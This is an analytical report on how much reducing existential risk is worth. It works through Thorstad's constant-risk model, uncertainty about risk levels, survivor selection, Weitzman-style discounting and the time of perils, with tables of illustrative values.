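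How much the usual method overstates the gain depends on the kind of uncertainty we have. If every risk from one in a million to 40% is equally likely, the average risk is 20%, the saved-world mean is 5v and the prior mean is about 32v, so the usual method overstates the gain by a factor of only 6.4. Very low risks make up too little of the range to matter much. If we are instead unsure of even the order of magnitude over the same range, a risk between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand is as likely as one between 1% and 10%. The saved-world mean is then about 32v and the prior mean about 77,500v, so the factor is about 2,400. People who disagree about existential risk often disagree by orders of magnitude, so the second kind of uncertainty is probably closer to our situation.

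### Why the gain cannot exceed one century

In the Simple Model, no intervention confined to this century can be worth more than v. It doesn't matter how the intervention spreads its effect over the world types, or how likely we think each level of risk is. An intervention can't remove more risk than there is, so dᵢ is at most rᵢ, and

Σ pᵢ × dᵢ × v/rᵢ ≤ Σ pᵢ × v = v

The same result follows without algebra. At best, an intervention could remove all of this century's risk. Humanity would then be certain to survive the century, and at the end of it would face the same risk and have the same prospects as it does now. The intervention would therefore add only one century to the future humanity could already expect.

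This limit also applies to equal absolute reductions, which looked more promising because they avoid the penalty. If the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.02%, the largest reduction possible in both worlds is 0.02 percentage points, because that is the safer world's entire risk. Since the reduction is the same in both worlds, we can multiply it by the prior mean, which gives 0.0002 × 2,502.5v, or about half a century's value. An intervention whose effects outlast the century can be worth more than v.

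With ten billion people alive at any time, a century contains a trillion years of human life, so removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a hundred billion years. This is what Ord meant by a value that is large but not overwhelming. Ord also thought the benefit roughly matched the difficulty of achieving it, since halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance.

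The limit matters more for very small reductions, which give the astronomical argument its force. Thorstad considers an action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk. Its value is a trillionth of a century, or one year of life in a world of ten billion people. Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

### If later centuries are worth more

The argument for the limit assumed that the next century will be no better than this one. Future centuries might have more people, living longer and better lives. If so, adding a century at the front also gives humanity a better chance of reaching those more valuable centuries. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes a race between improving conditions and accumulating risk.

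Thorstad considers two rates of improvement. With linear growth, the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, the surviving future is worth v/r², and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r. With quadratic growth, the Nth century is worth N² times as much as the present one, and the other two values become v(2 − r)/r³ and fv(2 − r)/r². An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction at a constant speed. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

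| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth increases the value of the intervention at every level of risk, but far more when risk is low. At a risk of 20%, the intervention is worth less than five times as much as the present century, even with quadratic growth. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about risk is a bigger obstacle to astronomical value the more optimistic one is about growth.

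Thorstad draws this conclusion by comparing one known level of risk with another. If we are unsure about the risk, growth also changes how much each type of world contributes to the gain. Without growth, each type contributes in proportion to its probability, so the dangerous and safe worlds in our example contribute equally. With linear growth, the gain is 0.5v in the dangerous world and 500v in the safe one. The average is 250v, and the safe world contributes 99.9% of it despite accounting for only one rescue in a thousand.

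So for a person who gives even odds to a 20% risk, the expected gain includes half the figure in the last column of the table as well as half the figure in the first, provided the intervention really does remove a tenth of the risk in the safe world. If it helps only in the dangerous world, it lowers the average risk by almost as much, 1 percentage point instead of 1.001, but the gain falls from 0.1v to 0.05v without growth and from 250v to 0.25v with linear growth.

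The usual method, multiplying the average fall in risk by the average future, overstates the value even more with linear growth. It gives about 125,000v, which is 500 times too much, compared with 250 times without growth. The overstatement can't get much larger, because the ceiling on the penalty here is 10.01% ÷ 0.02%, or about 500.

Faster growth than this soon becomes hard to believe. If value grows exponentially, and quickly enough to make up for the risk, the expected value of the future is infinite. Sittler notes that growth of about 11% per century would be enough at a risk of 10% per century, and that the world's population more than tripled in the last hundred years. But such growth would have to continue forever. Thorstad calculates that if income per head kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Sittler thinks physics allows at most cubic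 growth in the long run, because a civilisation can spread outwards only at a limited speed and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.

A better objection, from a commenter on Thorstad's forum post, is that value might rise very quickly and then level off. The commenter argued that humanity could eventually achieve more than a billion times as much value per century as it does now, given how little of the sun's energy we use. Thorstad had not modelled this kind of growth and suggested that the commenter do so.

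A rough version is easy to calculate. Suppose each century is worth v for the next m centuries, counting this one, and a billion times v after that. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth about

f × (1 − r)ᵐ × 1,000,000,000v

With a risk of 20% and a tenth of it removed, this comes to 80 million v if the boom starts next century and about 11 million v if it starts after ten centuries. Both gains are astronomical, and neither requires the risk to fall. The saved world still lasts only five centuries on average, but some of those centuries are enormously valuable. But if the boom starts after a hundred centuries, the dangerous world has about one chance in five billion of surviving until then, and the gain falls back to roughly 0.1v. A safe world would almost certainly survive that long, and the same intervention would gain about 98 million v.

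The Simple Model's modest values therefore depend on constant risk and also on an assumption about the next thousand years or so. The error from using the wrong average is less sensitive to that assumption. If the boom starts next century and we give equal odds to the two levels of risk, the usual method still overstates the gain by a factor of about 280. A boom on this scale would probably also scatter people over many settlements, which might lower the risk. If it did, the Simple Model would no longer apply.

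### Does preventing extinction only postpone it?

Vasco Grilo's *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (June 2024) reaches a conclusion like Ord's by a different route. Grilo accepts that the future has an astronomical expected value, and puts it at 1.4 × 10⁵² lives. But reducing extinction risk gains hardly any of that value if the probability it frees goes to futures only slightly better than extinction. A pen that disappears from your desk within ten minutes is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than across the solar system, and the freed probability is likewise more likely to go to futures close to extinction in value.

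To illustrate how quickly the effect might fade, Grilo supposes that the extra probability going to a future worth x lives shrinks in proportion to e⁻ˣ. Such futures then contribute to the gain in proportion to x × e⁻ˣ. For a future worth 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, that product is a decimal point followed by about 6 × 10⁵¹ zeros before the first other digit, so the contribution is negligible.

Grilo applies the same reasoning even when an enormous future is nearly certain. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future worth 10¹⁰⁰ and a 1% chance of extinction. Grilo argues that eliminating the extinction risk would move that 1% to a neighbouring future, perhaps one worth 9. The gain would then be 0.09, rather than the roughly one hundredth of 10¹⁰⁰ that one would expect.

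In the comments, Toby Crisford pointed out that if we prevent extinction in 2025 and the chance of reaching the far future stays the same, then extinction in 2026 or soon afterwards must have become more likely, even given that we survived 2025. Grilo agreed. Crisford found this increase in later risk very hard to believe, since people who had learned to avoid extinction in one year should be no worse at it in the next. The chance of reaching the far future is the product of the chances of surviving each year along the way, so if the first chance rises, the product stays the same only if the later ones fall by exactly enough to offset it.

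The Simple Model shows how the freed probability is distributed when risk is constant. A saved world has a 1 − r chance of surviving the next century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the next two, and so on. This is very nearly exponential decay, so Grilo picked a reasonable shape, and most of the freed probability does go to the nearer futures.

But the scale is far off. Since x counts lives, a decay of e⁻ˣ means that the average saved future contains one life. Grilo counts 80 million lives per year of human existence, so that future would last about 0.4 seconds. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the average saved world lasts five centuries and contains 40 billion lives. With a risk of 0.02% per century, it contains 40 trillion. Grilo offered the formula only as an illustration and wasn't committed to its exact shape. But the argument still needs a reason for such fast decay, and constant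 risk provides one only if the risk is far higher than anyone thinks.

The consequence that Crisford found so odd turns out to be partly true once we are unsure about the risk. Take equal odds on 20% and 0.02% again. If humanity survives this century unaided, the chance of extinction in the next is 8.90%. If someone removes a tenth of this century's risk and humanity survives, the chance is 9.02%. Nobody has become worse at avoiding extinction, and no world is more dangerous than it was. The intervention has let more dangerous worlds through, so they make up a larger share of the survivors. (Over many centuries those worlds die out again, which makes the average risk among the survivors fall even though each world's own risk stays the same.)

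This offsets only part of the benefit. The intervention makes survival this century about one percentage point more likely. A hundred centuries later, roughly a thousandth of that extra probability is left, nearly all of it in the safe world. Grilo is right that very little of the extra probability reaches the distant future, but what remains provides half of the intervention's value because the safe world's future is a thousand times longer.

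Dan Keys, another commenter, argued for astronomical value by imagining a great many civilisations like ours. Some will go on to have enormous futures, and some of those will have had a narrow escape first. Other civilisations just like them must have been unlucky, and saving one of these would save an enormous future. Keys added that the argument works only if such cases are not so rare that their rarity cancels out the size of the future. In the Simple Model, rarity and size cancel exactly, because a civilisation with a tenth of the risk has ten times the future but needs rescuing a tenth as often.

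Crisford also gave a formula for the gain. Let p be the chance of extinction in the coming period, and let U be the expected value of the future given that we survive it. The future is then worth (1 − p)U, so lowering p adds value equal to the reduction times U. If U is astronomical and the reduction isn't tiny, the gain must be astronomical too.

This formula works if there is only one level of risk. If there are several, U is the survivors' mean, which changes with p. In our example, U starts at about 2,780v, and multiplying it by the fall in p of 1.001 percentage points gives a gain of 27.8v. But the intervention also adds more worlds with short futures to the survivors, which lowers U to about 2,749v. The value of the future therefore rises only from 2,501.5v to 2,501.6v. This gain of 0.1v is the same as we found earlier, because the drop in U offsets nearly all of the gain that the formula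 predicts. The formula gives the right answer only if U stands for the saved-world mean.

Like Grilo, Crisford doubted that reducing extinction risk is astronomically cost-effective, but for Ord's reason. If the future is astronomically valuable, the risk must be astronomically low in most centuries. That leaves very little risk to remove now, unless this century is an exception.

Fin Moorhouse described a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, whose only hope is a dangerous week at sea on a life raft. This person will either die within the week or probably live for decades, so making the voyage safer adds a great deal to their life expectancy. Moorhouse thought it unclear how closely humanity's situation resembles this one. If the risk to humanity stays constant, the two are hardly alike, because the castaway would have to put to sea again every week after reaching port. If each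 voyage carries a 20% risk, a castaway who survives this one lives five weeks on average, counting the week of the voyage.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also commented on the post, proposed a test case in which a new hazard has a 1% chance of ending the universe at once and no other effect. Removing it must restore 1% of the expected value of the future, and if that value is astronomical, so is the gain. Grilo accepted the arithmetic but thought such a hazard would be practically impossible to remove. The hazard is equally likely to strike safe and dangerous worlds, so here the survivors' mean is the right multiplier. With our equal odds on the two levels of risk, the gain is about 25v, far above the limit of one century, because the hazard comes only once. If it came back every century, even the safe world would last only about 98 centuries on average, and removing the hazard this time would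 be worth about half of v.

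## Does risk fall for survivors because the dangerous worlds die out?

The chance of surviving a 20% risk per century for eighty centuries is about one in 57 million. If humanity is still here in 8,000 years, the risk was probably below 20% all along, or it fell. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post objected to constant-risk models for this reason. Humanity faces the risk of the eightieth century only if it has survived the first 79, and the worlds that survive that long are mostly those with less risk.

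The commenter compared this to forecasting a basketball season. If your best guess is that a team will win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, it was probably a better team than you thought, rather than a 30% team that got lucky. A forecaster who treats the 30% as a known fact rules out that explanation. Forecasts of that kind gave three of the thirty NBA teams that season less than one chance in a thousand of winning as many games as they did.

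The same thing happens in our example, where the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.02%. The longer humanity survives, the less likely it is that the risk is 20%.

| Centuries survived | Chance that the world is the dangerous one | Average risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.01% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.95% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 1.96% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 0.045% |

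Over thirty centuries, the average risk falls by a factor of more than 200, even though neither world becomes safer. It falls because the dangerous world has probably died out by then.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) studies this pattern in general. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things, such as books in print, to have longer futures the longer they have already lasted. Ord shows that uncertainty about a constant risk is enough to produce this effect, so it doesn't require the common explanation that such things grow more robust with age. If you don't know the half-life of a radioactive atom, each year it survives is evidence that the half-life is long. Your estimate of its remaining life rises, though the atom itself hasn't changed.

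The average risk among surviving worlds can fall even while each world becomes more dangerous. Ord proves this for risks that grow as a power of time, such as its square, when we are unsure of their scale. The effect disappears if the risks grow exponentially. So a forecast that risk will fall if we survive doesn't imply that the world will become safer.

Selection can make a large difference even within a century. The post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* compares two forecasts that start with a 5% chance of nuclear war per year. If the true risk is 5% every year, the chance of avoiding war for a hundred years is 0.6%. If 5% is an estimate that we would lower after each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the chance of war within the century is 76% with the first method and 57% with the second. In the comments, one participant cautioned that the underlying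 risk is unlikely to stay fixed over very long periods.

### Weitzman's result

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the same mathematics for a different problem. Governments compare present costs with future benefits using a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Each possible rate implies a discount factor, which is what one dollar at a future date is worth today. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that we should average these discount factors rather than the rates themselves.

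Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and a project will pay a million dollars in 300 years. That payment is worth about $49,800 today at 1%, and less than a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average of these two values is about $24,900. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give about six dollars.

For constant rates, Weitzman's effective rate at time t is

R(t) = Σ wⱼ rⱼ, with each weight wⱼ proportional to pⱼe^(−rⱼt)

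Here pⱼ is the probability of rate rⱼ. The weights add up to one, and at the start they equal the probabilities. As t grows, weight shifts from the higher rates to the lowest rate that has any probability, so the effective rate R(t) falls towards that lowest rate. At any time, it falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the current weights, so it falls fastest when we are most uncertain. Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, and Freeman, Groom and Pizer considered whether the United States should too.

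To apply this to extinction, we replace the discount rate with the risk and the discount factor with the chance of surviving until t. Ord notes that the mathematics is identical. The result may be better justified here than in economics. Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate if we judge projects by their expected value at a future date instead of their expected value today. Economists then had to explain why Weitzman's average was the right one. Survival involves no such choice, because the chance of surviving for t centuries is the average of the chances in the different worlds, weighted by how probable each world is.

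### Shulman's argument from safe states

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, used Weitzman's result against Thorstad in a 2022 forum comment. Shulman thinks that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, technology and stable institutions will probably bring the extinction rate close to zero. He wrote that if the chance of reaching such a state is over 50%, civilisation's life expectancy is "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%". He concluded that Thorstad's argument requires more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach it.

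Shulman suggested that the risk in a safe state would be about one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as our world being a simulation that gets switched off. At that risk, civilisation would last a hundred million years on average. A 50% chance of reaching the safe state still gives an expected future of about fifty million years, and a 1% chance gives about a million. Doubt about reaching safety therefore shortens the expected future far less than a constant 20% risk per century, which would cut it to a few centuries.

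This is a good argument that the expected future is long. Whether the average rescue is also valuable depends on which worlds reach the safe state. If every world that survives this century has a 50% chance of reaching it, however dangerous the world is now, then a saved world can expect about fifty million years as well. If the worlds that reach it are the ones that were never in much danger, then saved worlds hardly benefit. Shulman had the first case in mind, since he expects risk to fall within a surviving civilisation. But Weitzman's theorem applies to both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

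The example with two constant risks shows that the theorem has little bearing on saved worlds when no world's risk changes over time. If we set the safe world's risk at one in a million instead of 0.02%, the prior mean rises from about 2,500 centuries to about 500,000, as we would expect from Weitzman's result. But under proportional reduction, the saved-world mean stays at ten centuries.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, has this difficulty. It starts from the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate that the annual risk of extinction is 0.1% and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If both estimates are equally credible, the effective discount rate is much closer to Ng's, and the post infers that addressing any particular existential risk becomes significantly more valuable.

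If we take Ng's risk estimate to be a tenth of Stern's, humanity can expect 1,000 years under Stern's estimate and 10,000 under Ng's. With equal weight on each, the prior mean is 5,500 years. This is the right multiplier for a hazard that is equally large under both estimates, as an asteroid might be. If a hazard instead makes up the same share of the total risk under both, ten of every eleven rescues happen in Stern's world, and the mean future of the saved worlds is about 1,800 years. If the hazard exists only in Stern's world, that mean is 1,000 years, and the chance that Ng is right adds nothing to the value of a rescue.

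### When every level of risk is equally likely

A reader of Muñoz Morán's report on risk mitigation proposed a simple model of survivor selection. Suppose the per-century risk is constant but unknown, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The average risk is then 1/2, so that is the chance of extinction in the first century. The chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all these values of r:

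∫₀¹ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 1)

Humanity has a 1/2 chance of surviving one century and a 1/3 chance of surviving two. If it survives the first, its chance of surviving the second is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, so the risk in the second century is 1/3. In general, the risk in the nth century, given survival until then, is 1/(n + 1). Pierre-Simon Laplace found this rule two centuries ago by considering an urn with an unknown proportion of black and white balls. Each white ball we draw from it makes a black one less likely next time.

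To find how many centuries humanity can expect to survive, add up its chances of surviving at least one, at least two, and so on:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum grows without limit, so the expected future is infinite, even though humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving this century. The mean future among survivors is also infinite.

Under proportional reduction, the saved-world mean is again v ÷ E[r]. The average risk here is 1/2, so the average saved world gets

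v ÷ 1/2 = 2v

That is two centuries, including the century of the rescue. Removing a tenth of the risk raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, so it gains 0.05 × 2v = 0.1v, the same as at any known level of risk. The usual method would multiply the five points by an infinite future.

The saved worlds do so badly because most of them are dangerous. The next table compares the worlds that survive this century unaided with the worlds that someone saves. The risk for each century is conditional on the world surviving to the start of that century.

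| Century after this one | Risk if the world survived unaided | Risk if someone saved it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| nth | 1/(n + 2) | 2/(n + 2) |

The most dangerous of the saved worlds also perish first, so the average risk among the rest declines. But it is always twice the risk among worlds that survived unaided, and this is enough to make their expected future two centuries instead of infinite. The chance that a saved world survives the next n centuries is 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is 1/3 for one century, 1/6 for two and 1/10 for three. Adding these chances for every n, along with 1 for the present century, gives an expected future of exactly two centuries.

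A starting risk of one half may seem far too high for a species that has already lasted some 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule, applied to that record, would put the risk in the next century at about one in 3,000. The mean future of a saved world would then be about 3,000 centuries, because past survival is evidence about every world that is still here, including those that now need saving. A world saved now therefore has a longer expected future because of selection that has already happened, but selection still to come doesn't add to it. The long record is reassuring only about hazards that existed throughout it, though, and humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for less than one century.

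### An apparent decline and a real one

In a different model, everyone knows that the risk is 1/2 this century and will be 1/3 in the next, 1/4 in the one after, and so on, because defences keep improving. Humanity's chance of surviving n centuries is again 1/(n + 1), as in the model with an unknown constant risk. A forecaster would draw the same graph of risk over time in both models, and nobody could tell from how long humanity lasted which model was right.

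The value of a rescue depends on why risk falls among survivors. If defences really are improving, a world saved this century faces the same falling risks as any other survivor, and its expected future is infinite. If the risk is constant but unknown, the expected future of a saved world is two centuries.

The contrast holds even when the expected futures are finite. If a world is equally likely to have a constant risk of 20% or 0.02% per century, the average risk among survivors falls from 10% to under 0.05% in thirty centuries, which looks just like a time of perils. If a single world's risk actually fell that way, averting a catastrophe this century would add 2,780 centuries in expectation, compared with ten when each world's risk is constant.

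The reply to Thorstad that risk will fall, given survival, could therefore be true without making prevention more valuable. Survivor selection makes the prior mean and the survivors' mean very large because both include the safe worlds, but the saved-world mean remains much smaller. All three rise only if risk falls in the worlds that are dangerous now.

One participant reported that some people find the claim that risk falls among survivors almost trivial, while others think it insane. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the two kinds of decline. The claim is nearly trivial if it means that average risk falls among survivors when each world's risk is constant but we don't know how high it is. This does not mean that the saved worlds become safe.

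### Infinite expectations

Muñoz Morán shows that the expected value of the future is finite if the risk approaches some level above zero and the value of each period doesn't grow exponentially. Under these conditions, the chance of survival eventually shrinks by a nearly constant proportion each period. If value grows only linearly, quadratically or cubically, its percentage growth per period shrinks towards zero, so the falling chance of survival eventually outweighs it. The same is true if value grows rapidly and then levels off. Muñoz Morán notes that the proofs fail if the risk decays exponentially to zero.

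The reader who proposed the uniform model found a permanent minimum risk implausible. Muñoz Morán's calculations use a default annual risk of one in ten thousand after the time of perils. At that rate, a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have about one chance in 10⁴³ of lasting another million. Muñoz Morán agreed that a much lower figure might be more realistic.

Another commenter pointed out that the expected value can be infinite even if every world has a minimum risk above zero, as long as we are unsure what the minimum is. The commenter compared this to the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The prize is always finite, but its expected value is infinite because each further toss is half as likely and pays twice as much.

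In a version with world types, suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the risk is 1/2 per century forever, a 1/4 chance that it is 1/4, a 1/8 chance that it is 1/8, and so on. Every world satisfies Muñoz Morán's condition and has a finite expected future, but the prior mean is infinite because each of the infinitely many types adds one century to it. For example, a world with a risk of 1/8 has an expected future of eight centuries and a probability of 1/8. The average risk is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and the saved-world mean is three centuries.

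The commenter added that any positive credence in a distribution like this makes the overall expected value infinite or undefined, and that giving it zero credence would be overconfident. That may be right, but an intervention that removes a fraction f of this century's risk still gains exactly fv in every world type. We can't calculate the gain by subtracting the expected value of the whole future without the intervention from its value with it, because infinity minus infinity has no definite answer. We can avoid this problem by comparing the future with and without the intervention within each world type first, and then averaging the differences.

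Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of the future may be undefined, because enormously good and enormously bad futures may both be likely enough to make the positive and negative parts of the sum each infinite. He proposes a stronger version of expected value theory that could still rank our options.

Ord gives a reason not to rely too heavily on infinite averages. They depend entirely on durations far longer than any for which we have evidence, and some unforeseen phenomenon might cut those durations off. In the uniform model, suppose nothing can last more than a billion years. The prior mean, which counts the present century in full, is then the sum of the first ten million terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. This sum grows so slowly that the prior mean is only about 17 centuries, and the survivors' mean is about 31. The saved-world mean is still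 two centuries, so the usual method would overstate the value of a proportional reduction by a factor of about eight, instead of infinitely.

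## How much does a time of perils restore the value of the saved world?

A saved world has a long future only if its risk of later catastrophe falls. The time of perils hypothesis predicts that it will, and *High risk, low reward* adds this hypothesis to the Simple Model. The risk is r per century for N centuries, including this one. If humanity survives them, the risk drops to a much lower level, rₗ, and stays there. Every century is still worth v.

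Let V_SAFE be the value of the future at the moment the perils end. The risk is constant from then on, so the Simple Model's formula applies:

V_SAFE = v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ

With a later risk of 0.01% per century, this is 9,999 centuries' worth of value.

Now take a world that somebody saves this century. It gets this century's value, v, and it has a 1 − r chance of surviving each of the N − 1 perilous centuries that remain. During the perils it can therefore expect

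v + (1 − r)v + … + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹v = v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r

It also has a (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ chance of getting through the rest of the perils, after which its future is worth V_SAFE. Adding the two parts gives the surviving future:

F = v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V_SAFE

As before, removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains fr × F, which is now

f{[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]v + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V_SAFE}

The part containing v is always less than fv, the value of the same intervention in the Simple Model. Any astronomical value must come from the part containing V_SAFE, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor.

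The time of perils hypothesis raises the value of the saved world most if the perils end with this century (N = 1). Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fr × v/rₗ. If the risk is 20% now and 0.01% per century later, a saved world has an expected future of 10,000 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 200v. If the risk stayed at 20%, the same reduction would be worth 0.1v.

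If the perils end this century, pessimism about present risk also strengthens the case for prevention, as some people expected. In the Simple Model, the present risk cancelled out of the gain because a higher risk also made the future after a rescue less valuable. Here that future no longer depends on the present risk, so the intervention is worth 200v when the risk is 20% and only 20v when it is 2%.

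### How short the perils must be, and how safe the world afterwards

Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk during the perils is 20%. This report adds the column for a single perilous century, using the same formula.

| Risk per century after the perils | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
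| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

A tenfold fall in the later risk multiplies the gain by about ten as long as the perils are short. Even a drop from 20% to 1%, a huge improvement in safety by most standards, leaves the intervention worth no more than two centuries. Lengthening the perils reduces the gain even more, because each extra century removes another fifth of the worlds that would have reached safety. With fifty perilous centuries, the saved world has about one chance in 56,000 of surviving the rest of them, so the later risk hardly matters.

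*High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second has about four chances in 10³⁶ of surviving the year, and would do better to make the remaining days as happy as possible. Thorstad thinks humanity is more like the second person if the time of perils is long.

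The comparison assumes that each precaution works for only one day. If a doctor could cure the condition outright, the cure would be worth more to the person facing a year of danger than to the one facing a weekend. Similarly, ending a ten-century time of perils one century early would be worth about 268v if the later risk is 0.01%, which is about as much as removing all the risk from one of those centuries.

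Even if we were certain that the perils would end, most rescued worlds might still have short futures. Suppose there are ten perilous centuries with a 20% risk in each. About half of the worlds saved this century perish within the next three, and 87% perish before the danger passes. Saved worlds still get about 1,350 centuries on average, but nearly all of those centuries come from the 13% of worlds that reach safety.

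Ord's remark that there is no sweet spot was about constant risk, but a time of perils does have one. The main term in the value of reducing this century's risk is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which is largest when r equals 1/N. At lower levels there is little risk to remove, and at higher levels the saved world probably perishes in a later perilous century. If the perils last ten centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 17v when the risk in each perilous century is 2%, 39v when it is 10%, 27v when it is 20% and only about 1v when it is 50%.

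The table's limits on length and later risk hold only if safe centuries are worth roughly as much as ours, but they might be worth far more. Suppose the billionfold boom considered earlier begins once the perils end. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 1%, the gain is then about 1.6 billion v. With fifty perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, it is still about 3.6 million v. Thorstad therefore goes too far in concluding that once the perils approach fifty centuries, or the later risk approaches 1%, it becomes very hard to see how further changes to the model could make prevention extremely valuable.

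The perils also don't have to be short for certain. Suppose they are equally likely to last two centuries or fifty, with a later risk of 0.01%. The gain is the average of 160v and 0.1v, or 80v. Someone who put the average length of 26 centuries into the formula would get about 0.9v. The short possibility supplies nearly all the value, so the probability that the perils will be short matters much more than their average length. (Both possibilities have the same risk this century, so here the ordinary probabilities are the right weights for a rescue too.)

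### Borrowing from the wrong worlds

So far we have assumed that the risk will fall, but we have to allow for at least three types of world. In a permanently vulnerable world, risk is high now and stays high. In a temporarily vulnerable world, it is high now and low later. In an always-safe world, it was never high.

In the comments under Thorstad's forum post of August 2022, one participant, crediting a friend with the idea, described how these types can get mixed up. The important part of our risk reduction happens in temporarily vulnerable worlds. But a careless estimate can "borrow" its risk reduction from permanently vulnerable worlds, where someone might avert many extinctions, and its large future from worlds that were never vulnerable. To the extent that these are different worlds, the commenter said, the true expected value can be "a noticeably smaller slice".

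The commenter gave no numbers. Suppose that both kinds of vulnerable world face a 20% risk this century, and that in a temporarily vulnerable world the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, the same as in an always-safe world.

| | Permanently vulnerable | Temporarily vulnerable | Always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk this century | 20% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Risk in each later century | 20% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
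| Surviving future | 5v | 10,000v | 10,000v |

One forecaster gives these types probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. Another is much more doubtful that a dangerous world will become safe, and gives them 69.9%, 0.1% and 30%. Both consider an intervention that removes a tenth of the risk in every type.

| | 10% temporarily vulnerable | 0.1% temporarily vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk this century | 14% | 14% |
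| Chance that humanity survives this century and enters a low-risk future | 38% | 30% |
| Prior mean | 4,003v | 3,014v |
| Saved-world mean | 1,435v | 21v |
| Gain by the usual method | 56v | 42v |
| True gain | 20v | 0.3v |

The forecasters agree about how dangerous this century is, and their prior means for humanity's long-run prospects differ by only a quarter. But the intervention is worth 67 times as much on the first forecaster's view as on the second's.

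The borrowing in the first forecaster's estimate arises because the usual method multiplies the average reduction in risk by the average future. This gives the same result as drawing two worlds at random, multiplying the reduction in one by the future of the other, and averaging over all such draws. The permanently vulnerable worlds contribute 1.2 percentage points to the average reduction, and the always-safe worlds contribute 3,000v to the average future. Multiplying these gives 36v, so nearly two-thirds of the intervention's estimated value of 56v comes from combining a reduction and a future that no actual world has together.

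Another 12v comes from pairing the reduction in permanently vulnerable worlds with the future of temporarily vulnerable ones, and 6v comes from pairing the reduction in temporarily vulnerable worlds with the future of always-safe ones. Only one draw in a hundred takes both the reduction and the future from a temporarily vulnerable world, and those draws contribute 2v. In reality, the reduction in a temporarily vulnerable world always comes with that world's own future. Such worlds have a probability of 10%, so they actually contribute 20v, almost the entire gain.

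For the second forecaster, the usual method gives a gain of 42v, but 99% of that comes from combining the risk in permanently vulnerable worlds with the future of always-safe worlds. The true gain is 0.3v, of which 0.2v comes from temporarily vulnerable worlds, even though their probability is only one in a thousand.

### The chance that matters

The always-safe worlds need rescuing so rarely that we can almost ignore them when working out the saved-world mean. Let q be the chance that a world is temporarily vulnerable, given that it is vulnerable now. Then

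saved-world mean ≈ q × 10,000v + (1 − q) × 5v

The first forecaster's q is 10% ÷ 70%, or one in seven, and the second's is one in 700. This conditional chance accounts for nearly all the difference between them.

The overall chance of a long future can change greatly with little effect on the value of a rescue. If q stays at one in seven but the chance of an always-safe world is 90% instead of 30%, the prior mean rises from about 4,000v to 9,140v, while the saved-world mean rises only from 1,435v to 1,470v. If there are no always-safe worlds, both means are about 1,430v and the usual method is correct. Evidence that humanity was never in much danger therefore makes the expected future longer without making rescues much more valuable. It also makes rescues rarer, which reduces the gain from removing a given fraction of the risk.

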